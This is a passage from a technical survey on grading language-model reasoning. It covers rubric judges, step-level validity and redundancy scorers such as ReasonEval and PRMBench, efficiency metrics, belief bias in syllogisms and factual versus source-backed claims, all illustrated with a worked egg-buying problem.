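FLASK uses the same twelve definitions for every subject, but newer rubrics often break a task into many small criteria written for the specific question. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for building and testing such rubrics. A criterion can be a yes-or-no question, a graded scale or a choice between unordered categories. The judge scores each criterion separately, so that its score on one is less likely to affect another, and it can mark a criterion as one it cannot assess.

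Criteria can have weights, including negative ones for faults. The software adds the positive weights of the criteria that a response meets, subtracts any penalties and divides by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for the egg problem gives 10 points for the right total, 5 for concluding that three boxes are needed and −5 for a false statement. Response (a), which takes a dozen to be ten, earns 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 out of 15, or 0.67. Response (c), which never says how many boxes are needed, also earns 10 out of 15. Only the scores on the separate criteria show that the two responses failed in different ways.

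Rao and Callison-Burch tried the software on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 yes-or-no criteria, about 14 per question. Scoring a quality with yes-or-no questions still requires judgment. Two judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts overall and on 27.9% of those that called for critical analysis.

They also built a test with deliberate conflicts between criteria, such as a reply that is false but sounds natural. A language model wrote the 100 conversations and their reference labels. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the labels for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four graded scales, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. It also scored too high, choosing "very satisfied" for 61 replies when only 19 had that label. If a judge gives nearly everything top marks on several scales,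 the scores on those scales will be similar even when the qualities they measure differ.

Small criteria can also depend on one another. In a test on students' chemistry answers, one criterion gave about two points for fully explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy, and another gave one point for partly explaining it. On the partial-explanation criterion, the judge matched the human graders on only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where they did not. The human graders probably gave that point only to answers that fell short of a full explanation, a rule that a judge can't infer from the words "partially explains" alone.

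Separate criteria were more useful when Rao and Callison-Burch revised the instructions that a small model followed to review scientific papers. They graded the reviews on ten criteria, gave a stronger model the list of failures and had it rewrite the instructions. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, but it hid two problems. The share of reviews that passed as concise fell from 100% to 50%, and 40% to 60% of the reviews still contained made-up details.

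## How are logical soundness and efficiency measured step by step?

FLASK's judge gives a response one score for its logic, so a low mark doesn't show which step went wrong. Many researchers therefore score each step separately and then combine the scores. They first have to split the trace into steps, often at sentence ends or blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that these steps vary in size because models learn different formats in training.

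### Four criteria for one step

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the qualities that researchers look for in a step into four criteria:

- Factuality: the step agrees with the question and with any documents that came with it.
- Step validity: the step contains no error of inference. In commonsense problems, researchers usually ask whether the earlier steps entail it, or at least don't contradict it. In mathematics, they ask whether the calculation is right.
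- Coherence: the earlier steps have supplied everything the step needs.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct final answer.

Logical soundness depends mostly on step validity, and efficiency on utility. Suppose a model has begun the egg problem with "A dozen is 12". Three possible next steps show how the criteria can give different results.

| Next step | Step validity | Coherence | Utility |
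|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × £3 = £9, so you pay £9." | Yes | No, since nothing has explained the 3 | Yes |
| "12 is an even number." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "30 ÷ 12 = 3, so you need 3 boxes." | No | Yes | Depends on the definition |

The last row depends on which of two definitions of utility a researcher uses. If a useful step is one that belongs to a correct solution, the false division isn't useful. If a useful step is one from which the model will probably reach the correct answer, the false division is very useful, because three boxes at £3 cost £9, which is correct.

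Coherence is the most subjective of the four. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another as unnecessary. In the egg problem, an adult might accept the jump to "3 × £3" while a child would need the missing division.

### Classifiers, trained scorers and judges

An entailment classifier is a language model that takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. To score a step, researchers use the question or the earlier steps as the first text and the new step as the second. Golovneva and colleagues use such a classifier to compute the self-consistency score in ROSCOE. The score depends on the pair of steps rated most contradictory, so one contradiction is enough to lower it.

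A test for contradiction misses some bad steps, though. Response (c) matched the 3 in 30 with the £3 price, which is a non sequitur but contradicts nothing. A test for entailment would catch it, but can also reject good steps if it compares steps in pairs. For example, "You need 3 boxes" doesn't follow from "30 ÷ 12 = 2.5" without the premise that shops sell only whole boxes. Lee and Hockenmaier report that on REVEAL, a set of annotated commonsense traces, a classifier was accurate at comparing steps with the supplied material but scored more than 10 points below judges on step validity.

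A trained step scorer, or "process reward model", is a language model whose last layer produces a score for each step. The score's meaning depends on the training labels. People can label steps as correct or incorrect, which is slow, or a program can have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it gets the right answer. The second method is faster, but it measures utility, so the incorrect step "30 ÷ 12 = 3" would get a high label. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, scorers trained on labels from such continuations were worse at finding invalid steps than scorers with the same base model trained on step-validity labels.

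Judges need no special training, but their prompts have to define what counts as an error. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, a 2026 paper on combining several traces, includes a prompt for scoring every step on correctness and redundancy. The prompt's example is a solution that miscalculates 15% of 80 as 120 and then concludes "Therefore the answer is 120". The example output gives both steps the lowest correctness score. But the conclusion follows from the line before it, so a grader who checks only whether each step follows would pass it. Depending on the definition of an error, a grader may therefore count one slip as one bad step, or also count every later step that uses the wrong number.

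### ReasonEval on five steps

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ReasonEval, a model that gives each step separate scores for validity and redundancy. It was trained on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in GPT-4's solutions to mathematics problems. A step is labeled positive if it is correct and helps solve the problem, neutral if it is correct but makes no progress, and negative if it is incorrect.

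ReasonEval estimates the probability of each label, and the three probabilities add up to 1. The scores for a step are:

- step validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)
- redundancy = p(neutral)

A solution's validity score is that of its least valid step, and its redundancy score is that of its most redundant step. Here is an example using a five-step answer to the egg problem, with invented probabilities.

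| Step | p(positive) | p(neutral) | p(negative) | Step validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A dozen is 12. | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 2. 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5. | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 3. Shops sell whole boxes, so you need 3. | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4. Three boxes hold 36 eggs, which is enough. | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 5. 3 × £3 = £9. | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
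| Whole solution | | | | 0.90 | 0.70 |

In their tests of the scorer, Xia and colleagues flagged a solution as invalid if its step-validity score was below 0.5 and as redundant if its redundancy score was above 0.15. This one would pass on logic, but the check in step 4 would make it fail on efficiency.

Now suppose step 5 contains the error "3 × £3 = £6" and its probabilities change to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95. The solution's step-validity score falls to 0.05 but its redundancy score stays at 0.70, so an error can lower one score without changing the other.

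A mistake in the check changes both scores. Suppose step 4 says "Three boxes hold 32 eggs, which is enough", with probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. Its step-validity score is 0.10, which is appropriately low. But its redundancy score also falls, to 0.06, and this lowers the redundancy score of the whole solution from 0.70 to 0.08. The solution now counts as efficient, although the check is still unnecessary and is now also wrong.

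This happens because both formulas include p(neutral), so a step's redundancy can never exceed its validity, and the two scores are structurally correlated. Xia and colleagues say redundancy concerns the utility of steps "given that they are valid". A formula matching that description would divide p(neutral) by p(positive) + p(neutral), giving the faulty check a redundancy of 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60.

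Solution length also links the scores, because an extra step can lower the minimum or raise the maximum but never do the reverse. Longer solutions will therefore tend to look both less sound and less efficient, even if their steps are just as good on average.

Xia and colleagues report that the minimum works much better than an average for step validity, while averages work slightly better for redundancy. The first claim is hard to check because, in the published comparison, the figures for the minimum are identical to the paper's results for single steps, and the figures for the arithmetic mean are identical to its results for a different formula. If the figures for the minimum are replaced with the whole-solution results from the main experiment, the minimum beats the geometric mean by 0.5 to 6 points for six of seven models.

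### Redundant steps are harder to find than invalid ones

Xia and colleagues tested ReasonEval on invalid steps using 159 solutions, all with correct final answers, and 83 of them contained an invalid step. For redundant steps, they used 300 solutions, half of which contained one. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a scorer rates a random flawed solution as worse than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

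The version that was best at finding invalid solutions had an AUC of 90.8 for them but only 62.7 for redundant ones. No version exceeded 65.6 for redundant solutions. Versions built on models that were better at mathematics were also better at finding invalid steps, but not redundant ones. Scores for redundancy were lower even though that test had the advantage of using solutions from the same collection as the training data, while the solutions in the test for invalidity came from different models.

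ROSCOE did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 49.6 and 57.5 on the two tests. But Xia and colleagues used only two of its repetition scores and left out its contradiction classifier, so its poor result on invalid steps is not surprising. Its poor result on redundancy, however, suggests that redundant steps often don't repeat earlier wording.

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar but smaller gap. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had OpenAI's GPT-4o plant one kind of flaw in each, such as a contradiction, a missing premise or an unnecessary step. They also included some correct alternative solutions. The benchmark has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. The scores below combine accuracy on good and flawed steps, and guessing gives 50. "Simplicity" covers redundant steps and circular reasoning, and "soundness" covers contradictions and false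 statements.

| Grader | Simplicity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Open trained scorers, average | 51.7 | 60.0 |
| Proprietary models as judges, average | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| People | 81.0 | 84.3 |

Xia and colleagues suggest that redundancy is harder because it is inherently ambiguous. That can't be the whole explanation, because people did almost as well on simplicity as on soundness. But planted redundancy may be easier for people to recognise than redundancy that occurs naturally.

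Another likely reason is that most trained scorers learn to pass correct steps, and a redundant step is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best open scorer for soundness, got 73.9 on soundness but 50.4 on redundant steps, about what guessing would give. The small version of ReasonEval, which was trained with the neutral label, got 61.0 on redundant steps, the highest of any open scorer. But the larger version got only 54.8, so the extra label doesn't guarantee a high score.

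Scorers also tended to approve too much. Small ReasonEval passed 95.5% of the good steps but caught only 21.2% of the flawed ones.

Song and colleagues then had seven scorers each choose the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems. A scorer's ability to find flawed steps had almost no relation to how often it chose a correct answer (rank correlation −0.05). But all seven scorers chose correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, so their ranking may be mostly chance, and the low correlation is weak evidence that step validity and utility are unrelated. Lee and Hockenmaier found a correlation between the two abilities in results from another group of scorers.

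### Ways to measure efficiency

Counting tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, does not require judging each step. If every word, number and symbol counts as one token, the good response to the egg problem has 23 tokens and response (d), which counts the boxes three times, has 46.

A raw token count means little without a baseline. *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) measures how many more tokens a model uses than the shortest trace that answered the same question correctly. *PREMISE* (2025) divides the length of the shortest correct trace by the length of the trace being graded.

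But the shortest trace with a correct answer may be unsound. Response (a), which treats a dozen as ten, reaches £9 in 15 tokens. If (a) is the standard, the good response scores 15 ÷ 23 = 0.65 and (d) scores 15 ÷ 46 = 0.33. The good response loses about a third of its marks because it uses the right number and mentions that shops sell whole boxes. Researchers could require the standard to be a sound trace, but then they would have to grade logical soundness before they could measure efficiency.

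*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) introduced a measure called outcome efficiency, based on when the right answer first appears. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, gives the formula as the average over all problems of

σ × (tokens up to the first correct answer ÷ all tokens),

where σ is 1 if the model produces a correct solution and 0 if it doesn't. If the good response ended with the eight-word check "Three boxes hold 36 eggs, which is enough", it would score 23 ÷ 31 = 0.74. Response (d) scores a perfect 1, because all its repetition comes before the £9.

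Outcome efficiency includes correctness by definition, because a wrong answer scores 0 however short it is. A model that solves 90% of problems and spends 60% of its tokens reaching the answer scores 0.54, the same as a model that solves 60% and spends 90% of its tokens reaching the answer, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model is accurate but goes on too long or is concise but often fails.

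A related measure, process efficiency, is the share of tokens spent on solutions that use a new approach. Tokens spent checking a division by counting up in twelves would count, but tokens spent repeating the same division would not. *THINK-Bench* (2025) records the tokens a model uses after its first correct answer and also scores the quality of the reflection in them.

Accuracy per token is the share of correct answers divided by the average length of a response. Xia and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 solutions, and then trained it again without the solutions that ReasonEval had flagged as redundant. The first model got 22.2% of its test problems right with 723 tokens per solution, and the second got 21.8% right with 682. That is 0.307 correct answers per 1,000 tokens for the first and 0.320 for the second, so the less accurate model scores higher. A model could also raise its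 accuracy per token by giving up quickly on hard problems.

### Are longer traces more often correct?

In most collections of traces, longer traces are wrong more often. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that traces with wrong answers were longer on three sets of mathematics problems. Xia and colleagues also found higher redundancy scores in solutions that missed the correct answer.

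But harder problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right 95% of the time, using about 200 tokens, and a hard one right 40% of the time, using about 2,000. Its long traces will be wrong far more often, even if length makes no difference on either problem. *Correct, Concise and Complete* confirms that length rises with difficulty on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The link is too weak for length to serve as a measure of difficulty, and *Performative Thinking?* (2025) calls it brittle.

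*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. The open model DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best group, where solutions were fairly short, and 44.4% of the time in the group with the longest solutions. For two other open models, QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy hardly changed with length. The researchers interpret DeepSeek-R1's long solutions as a sign that the model is struggling. That may be true, but each group contains different problems, so the longest solutions may be for the hardest ones.

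A better comparison uses several attempts at the same problem, as *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did for ten models on mathematics and science questions. Shorter attempts were more often correct, and the relation was stronger on harder questions. But the share of an attempt's steps that were part of failed approaches predicted mistakes better than its length did.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that on questions a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the model's average correct trace, or slightly shorter. Much shorter and much longer traces were both less accurate. On easy questions, length made little difference, except that accuracy dropped slightly among very long traces. On the hardest questions, the model failed at any length.

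Two attempts at the same question can differ in the quality of their plans as well as in length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) therefore compared traces that followed the same plan but spelled it out at different lengths. In ordinary samples from one Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. With the plan held fixed, the effect of length almost disappeared, and the pooled estimate for reasoning models on MATH-500 was −0.005. However, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with longer traces, as did some models without reasoning training on easy word problems. The result depends on a judge to decide which traces share a plan.

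When the plan is fixed, traces differ mostly in wording, which is closer to conciseness than to efficiency. These comparisons suggest that extra words are mostly harmless, while traces with many failed attempts are more likely to end in a wrong answer. They don't show that the failed attempts cause the wrong answers, because a model that lacks a method for solving a problem will probably make more attempts and also be wrong more often.

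A correlation between length and correctness across problems is therefore weak evidence about efficiency, because it could come entirely from differences in difficulty.

### Is checking a waste of tokens?

Outcome efficiency counts everything after the first correct answer as unnecessary. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model with high outcome efficiency as avoiding "redundant verification". The measure was based on evidence that when a model produced a correct answer, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time.

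Checking can still be worthwhile. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong 10% of the time, and a check corrects half of those mistakes without spoiling any right answers. Checking then raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, even though it looks wasteful afterwards on the 90% of problems where the first answer was already right. The 92% figure also implies that in up to 8% of cases the model needed a later attempt to find the correct answer.

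*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found that, among attempts at the same question, those with a larger share of reviewing were less accurate. Reviewing may cause errors, but models may also review more when something looks wrong, so the finding isn't enough to classify reviewing as waste.

Successful corrections can also lower the scores. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a wrong step followed by "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" will get low marks for both step validity and utility, because most step-by-step measures predate traces in which models revise their own reasoning. Under ReasonEval's rule, one such step would give the whole solution a low step-validity score, even if the model corrected the mistake in the next line.

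A fair measure would have to account for whether a check was worth the extra work, given the information the model had at the time. That depends on how likely a mistake was and how much it would matter. Counting the eggs again is probably excessive when £3 is at stake, but it might be worthwhile for a shop about to order 30,000 boxes.

### Formal checking, and two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis

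A formal proof in Lean gives the clearest measurement of step validity, because a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. The kernel doesn't check whether the assumptions are true in the real world, so if someone formalised response (a) with "a dozen is 10" as an assumption, the kernel would accept the arithmetic.

When a trace is written in ordinary prose, the result also depends on the translation into Lean, because the translator may fix a gap in the reasoning without noticing. In 2025, Lee and Hockenmaier knew of no attempt to grade written mathematical reasoning by matching it with formal proofs in this way.

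The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis show how far logical soundness and efficiency can diverge. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a particular function and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The communities confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The first step required human judgment, because a checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Experts in number theory had vetted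 the statement.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version proves the same five theorems with identical statements, and that both versions passed all his checks.

Both proofs therefore deserve full marks for logical soundness, but the original is more than 220 times as long. If we count lines instead of tokens, the ratio from *PREMISE* gives the original an efficiency of at most 76,000 ÷ 17,000,000, or about 0.004. This is an upper bound because someone may find an even shorter proof. Before 25 November, when no shorter proof was available for comparison, the same formula would have given the original a perfect score of 1.

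Sernau and colleagues also posted a readable edition of about 300,000 lines. It is four times as long as the compact edition and would score about 0.25 on the same measure, but a mathematician trying to understand the argument would probably prefer it.

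## Can the reasoning be sound when the facts are wrong?

Response (a) to the egg problem scored 5 for logical soundness despite its false premise that a dozen is ten. An inference can be valid even when its premises are false, because validity requires only that the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were.

These examples come from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

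| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

A valid argument can also lead from a false premise to a true conclusion, as (a) does when it reaches £9.

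### Belief bias

People tend to accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales because they judge the conclusion instead of the argument, which psychologists call belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) cites a 1983 study that found this bias in people, and tests whether language models have it too. The bias matters for grading because a judge that scores a step for logic also has to decide whether an argument is valid.

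The study used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about categories. Half had true conclusions and half had false ones. The table shows how often two models correctly classified an argument as valid or invalid, first when they answered immediately and then when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
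|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias by averaging two losses in accuracy, one on valid arguments when the conclusion is false and the other on invalid arguments when the conclusion is true. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average is 35 points when the model answers immediately and about 10 when it writes out its reasoning.

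The researchers also averaged a model's internal activity just before it answered "valid", did the same for "invalid", and took the difference as a direction that represents "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way. The two directions were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for other yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a request is harmless, had similarities to "valid" between −0.17 and 0.13. Pushing a model's activity along the "true" direction could flip its answer about whether an argument was valid. The researchers suspect that models learn to link validity with truth from their training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises.

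Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. On average, accuracy was 10.8 points higher when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. This gap is hard to interpret because they counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the agreement group are invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the conflict group are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points, without considering plausibility. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.2 3B (46.9 points), accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. The measure that Bertolazzi and colleagues use avoids this problem because it compares valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones.

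Four strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had gaps below 2 points and were almost always right in both groups. Smaller models still struggle. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest that scored systems on 960 syllogisms for both accuracy and freedom from belief bias. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found a strong bias in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. The model was more useful when it translated arguments into formulas and a theorem prover handled the logic.

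### Separate labels for facts and inferences

The cleanest way to separate reasoning ability from factual accuracy is to test both on the same statements. *BARDA* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) does this with 3,000 inferences, 1,787 valid and 1,213 invalid, built from 6,681 true statements and 2,319 false ones. In one example, the premises are that magnets can pick up wooden objects and that a pencil is made of wood, and the conclusion is that a magnet can pick up a pencil. The inference is valid even though the first premise is false.

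Some of the inferences came from experts' explanations of answers to science questions, and language models wrote the rest. Three crowdworkers voted on whether each inference was valid and whether each statement was true, except for statements the researchers had already taken to be true. Clark and colleagues then asked four OpenAI models, in separate prompts, whether each statement was true and whether each conclusion followed. All figures below are percentages of correct answers.

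| | GPT-3 (curie) | GPT-3 (davinci) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 74.1 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning accuracy | 63.1 | 78.0 | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| Valid, all statements true | 96.3 | 93.6 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| Valid, at least one statement false | 96.2 | 83.4 | 58.1 | 75.2 |
| Invalid, all statements true | 10.4 | 34.0 | 31.1 | 42.1 |
| Invalid, at least one statement false | 17.4 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 90.0 |

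These models are long out of date, but the results show that the two abilities can move in opposite directions. From the second model to the third, factual accuracy rose by 2 points while reasoning accuracy fell by about 6.

The lower rows show that about five of the six lost points came from valid inferences that involved a false statement. GPT-3.5 rejected 42% of these, and davinci rejected 17%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have been less likely to reason from false premises, with little other change in its logic.

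GPT-4 caught 90% of the invalid inferences when one of their statements was false, but only 42% when they were all true. This looks like belief bias. For comparison, a grader that ignored the logic and accepted an inference whenever all its statements were true would score 62% on reasoning.

Some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes are debatable, though. In one example, armor is made of metal and metal conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity. This inference is labeled "invalid", but a reader who knows that metal conducts electricity could supply the missing premise. Clark and colleagues define a valid inference as one that a person would reasonably make, which leaves room for disagreement. The labels for facts aren't perfect either. For example, an illustration in the paper marks "copper is magnetic" as true.

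*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) uses a similar design for longer arguments. Its 1,800 problems take one to nine steps and differ both in whether the conclusion follows and in whether the statements match what is known about the world.

### The same reasoning with different facts

Newer studies keep the reasoning the same and replace the facts. For *MemoReason* (2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten versions of every document with invented people, companies, dates and numbers, keeping totals and timelines consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of nine models, answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on the real documents and 92.3% on the invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, all nine models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points.

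The models seldom just repeated memorized answers. When they got one of these questions wrong on an invented document, their answer matched the real document's answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Memory could still have helped on the real documents, where partial recall of the answer might let a model detect a mistake. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the invented documents, so unfamiliar names alone probably don't explain the loss.

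Written reasoning removed most of the belief bias on syllogisms, but it didn't close this gap. The reasoning version of the small model OLMo 3 outscored a version without reasoning training by 15.0 points on real documents and 12.6 points on invented ones.

Models also have trouble when a document contradicts facts they learned in training. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half of a document's facts, then partly recovered as they replaced more. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) kept questions about real people and places but changed the supporting paragraphs to give invented answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of exactly correct answers fell from 59.1% to 50.9%, even though it was instructed to use only the paragraphs. A language model rewrote those paragraphs, so flaws in the rewriting could account for some of the drop.

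*IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) pairs 144 science problems with others that need the same steps but different knowledge. For example, finding the pressure of a gas is paired with finding the acidity of a solution, since both require recalling a formula, substituting numbers and calculating. The researchers compared models that reason at length with standard versions or counterparts. In 69 cases, the reasoning model solved a problem that the standard model did not, and in 63 of those it gained on only one problem of the pair. They conclude that reasoning mostly helped models retrieve the right knowledge, since better logic should have helped with both problems.

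But random slips could produce the same result. Suppose a standard model makes random arithmetic mistakes on 10% of problems and the reasoning model makes none. The standard model will fail exactly one problem in 18% of pairs and both problems in 1%. So in about 95% of the pairs where the reasoning model does better, it will do better on only one problem, even though none of these gains come from knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues do call their figure an upper bound, and the models they tested were fairly old.

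### True in the world, or backed by the source?

A claim can be false in the world but agree with the document a model was given, or be true but contradict it. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, a trace says that Albert Einstein died in 1965. This claim contradicts the source if a supplied document gives the correct year, 1955. It is also an invalid inference if the earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

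A grader can score either kind of factual support in detail by splitting a response into atomic claims, which each assert one thing, and calculating the share that pass. To check truth in the world, it looks up each claim in an encyclopedia, a textbook or another trusted reference. To check source support, it looks only at the supplied document, and a claim fails if the document contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

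Suppose the egg problem comes with a leaflet from the shop: "A dozen is 10 eggs. A box holds a dozen and costs £3." Here are the factual claims in response (a) and in the good response.

| Claim | Which response? | True in the world? | Backed by the leaflet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen is 10. | (a) | No | Yes |
| A dozen is 12. | Good response | Yes | No, it disagrees |
| Shops sell whole boxes. | Good response | Yes | No, it doesn't mention this |
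| A box costs £3. | Both | Yes | Yes |

Response (a) gets 1 out of 2 for truth and 2 out of 2 for source support. The good response gets 3 out of 3 for truth and 1 out of 3 for source support, so the two scores rank the responses in opposite orders. Which score matters more depends on how the response will be used. If this shop does put ten eggs in a box, a customer who wants 36 eggs should rely on the leaflet.

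*MemoReason* produces many cases of this disagreement by using invented documents. A correct answer repeats or combines invented facts, so a grader that checked it against an encyclopedia would often mark it wrong. Some questions ask for information that the document doesn't contain, and the right response is to say so. A model that answers one of these from memory may give a true answer, but the document doesn't support it.

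The share of claims that pass also depends on what counts as a claim. Suppose (a) also included "So 30 eggs fill exactly three boxes". This follows from its premises but is false if a box holds twelve. If the grader counts conclusions as claims, a single false premise can lower the factual score several times. If it counts only premises, it first has to identify them, which requires some understanding of the logic. A model can also raise its score by adding easy truths, such as "Hens lay eggs".

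Judging source support and judging step validity seem to require different skills. On the commonsense benchmark REVEAL, Lee and Hockenmaier found only a weak correlation between how well graders did at the two tasks.

Systems that search for their own documents can also fail by not finding the right ones. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) separates this from bad reasoning by testing a model in four settings: with no evidence, with the key concepts, with only the relevant documents, and with irrelevant documents mixed in. If a model succeeds with the concepts but fails with the documents, its main difficulty is probably extracting the information.

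### Medical and mathematical traces

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) checked the claims in medical reasoning traces step by step. GPT-4o split each trace into steps, turned the medical knowledge in each step into a question, looked up the answer in textbooks and judged whether the step agreed with it. The "knowledge index" is the share of steps that agreed. This is slightly coarser than checking atomic claims, because a step with two claims gets only one verdict.

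The researchers scored reasoning by "information gain". After each step, they had a second model estimate the probability of the correct answer. They converted this probability into perplexity, which falls as the answer becomes more probable, and averaged the drop in perplexity over all the steps.

The researchers tested small Qwen models before training, after fine-tuning on worked examples, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The knowledge index covers only medicine because they had no comparable reference for mathematics.

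| Training | Knowledge index, medicine | Information gain, medicine | Information gain, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.4 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Fine-tuning improved the models' medical knowledge but lowered their information gain, and the researchers conclude that it made their reasoning worse. The formula doesn't quite support this. If PPL₀ is the perplexity before the first step and PPLₜ is the perplexity after the last of t steps, the intermediate values cancel:

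information gain = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) ÷ t.

The score therefore depends only on the perplexity at the start and end of the trace and the number of steps. If perplexity falls from 9 to 1, a trace with four steps scores 2 and one with eight steps scores 1, even if every step in both is valid. The paper does report that fine-tuning added redundant steps. In mathematics, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.9%, although information gain fell.

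Information gain is thus closer to a measure of efficiency than of logical soundness. The study is reasonable evidence that training can improve factual accuracy while making traces less efficient, at least in models of this size. It provides little evidence about whether the steps followed from one another.

### Is commonsense a separate axis?

Researchers disagree about how to classify commonsense. Ye and colleagues give it its own axis, and Golovneva and colleagues make it a type of error. Lee and Hockenmaier have no separate criterion for it and treat commonsense reasoning as a kind of task, in which a model needs everyday knowledge to complete an inference.

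Familiarity alone can't separate commonsense facts from other facts, because it is a matter of degree. For example, BARDA includes the statements "Humans have hearts" and "The Dodo was flightless". Clark and colleagues use both to test factual accuracy, but another researcher might call the first one commonsense.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) instead treats knowledge retrieval and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, defining retrieval as recalling information with little or no transformation. On this view, recalling that shops sell whole boxes is mostly retrieval, while realising that this matters when the division gives 2.5, and rounding up, is closer to reasoning.

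Response (a) to the egg problem contains the false claim that a dozen is ten, which a grader can check by looking it up. The check is the same whether the mistake counts as one of commonsense or of factual knowledge, so a separate commonsense score adds little.

Response (b), by contrast, charges for two and a half boxes because it omits a premise, so a grader that checks atomic claims might find nothing wrong. A commonsense axis could catch the omission, but so could a logic axis that penalises missing premises. If (b) had added "Shops will sell you half a box", it would contain a false claim that a factual score could also catch.

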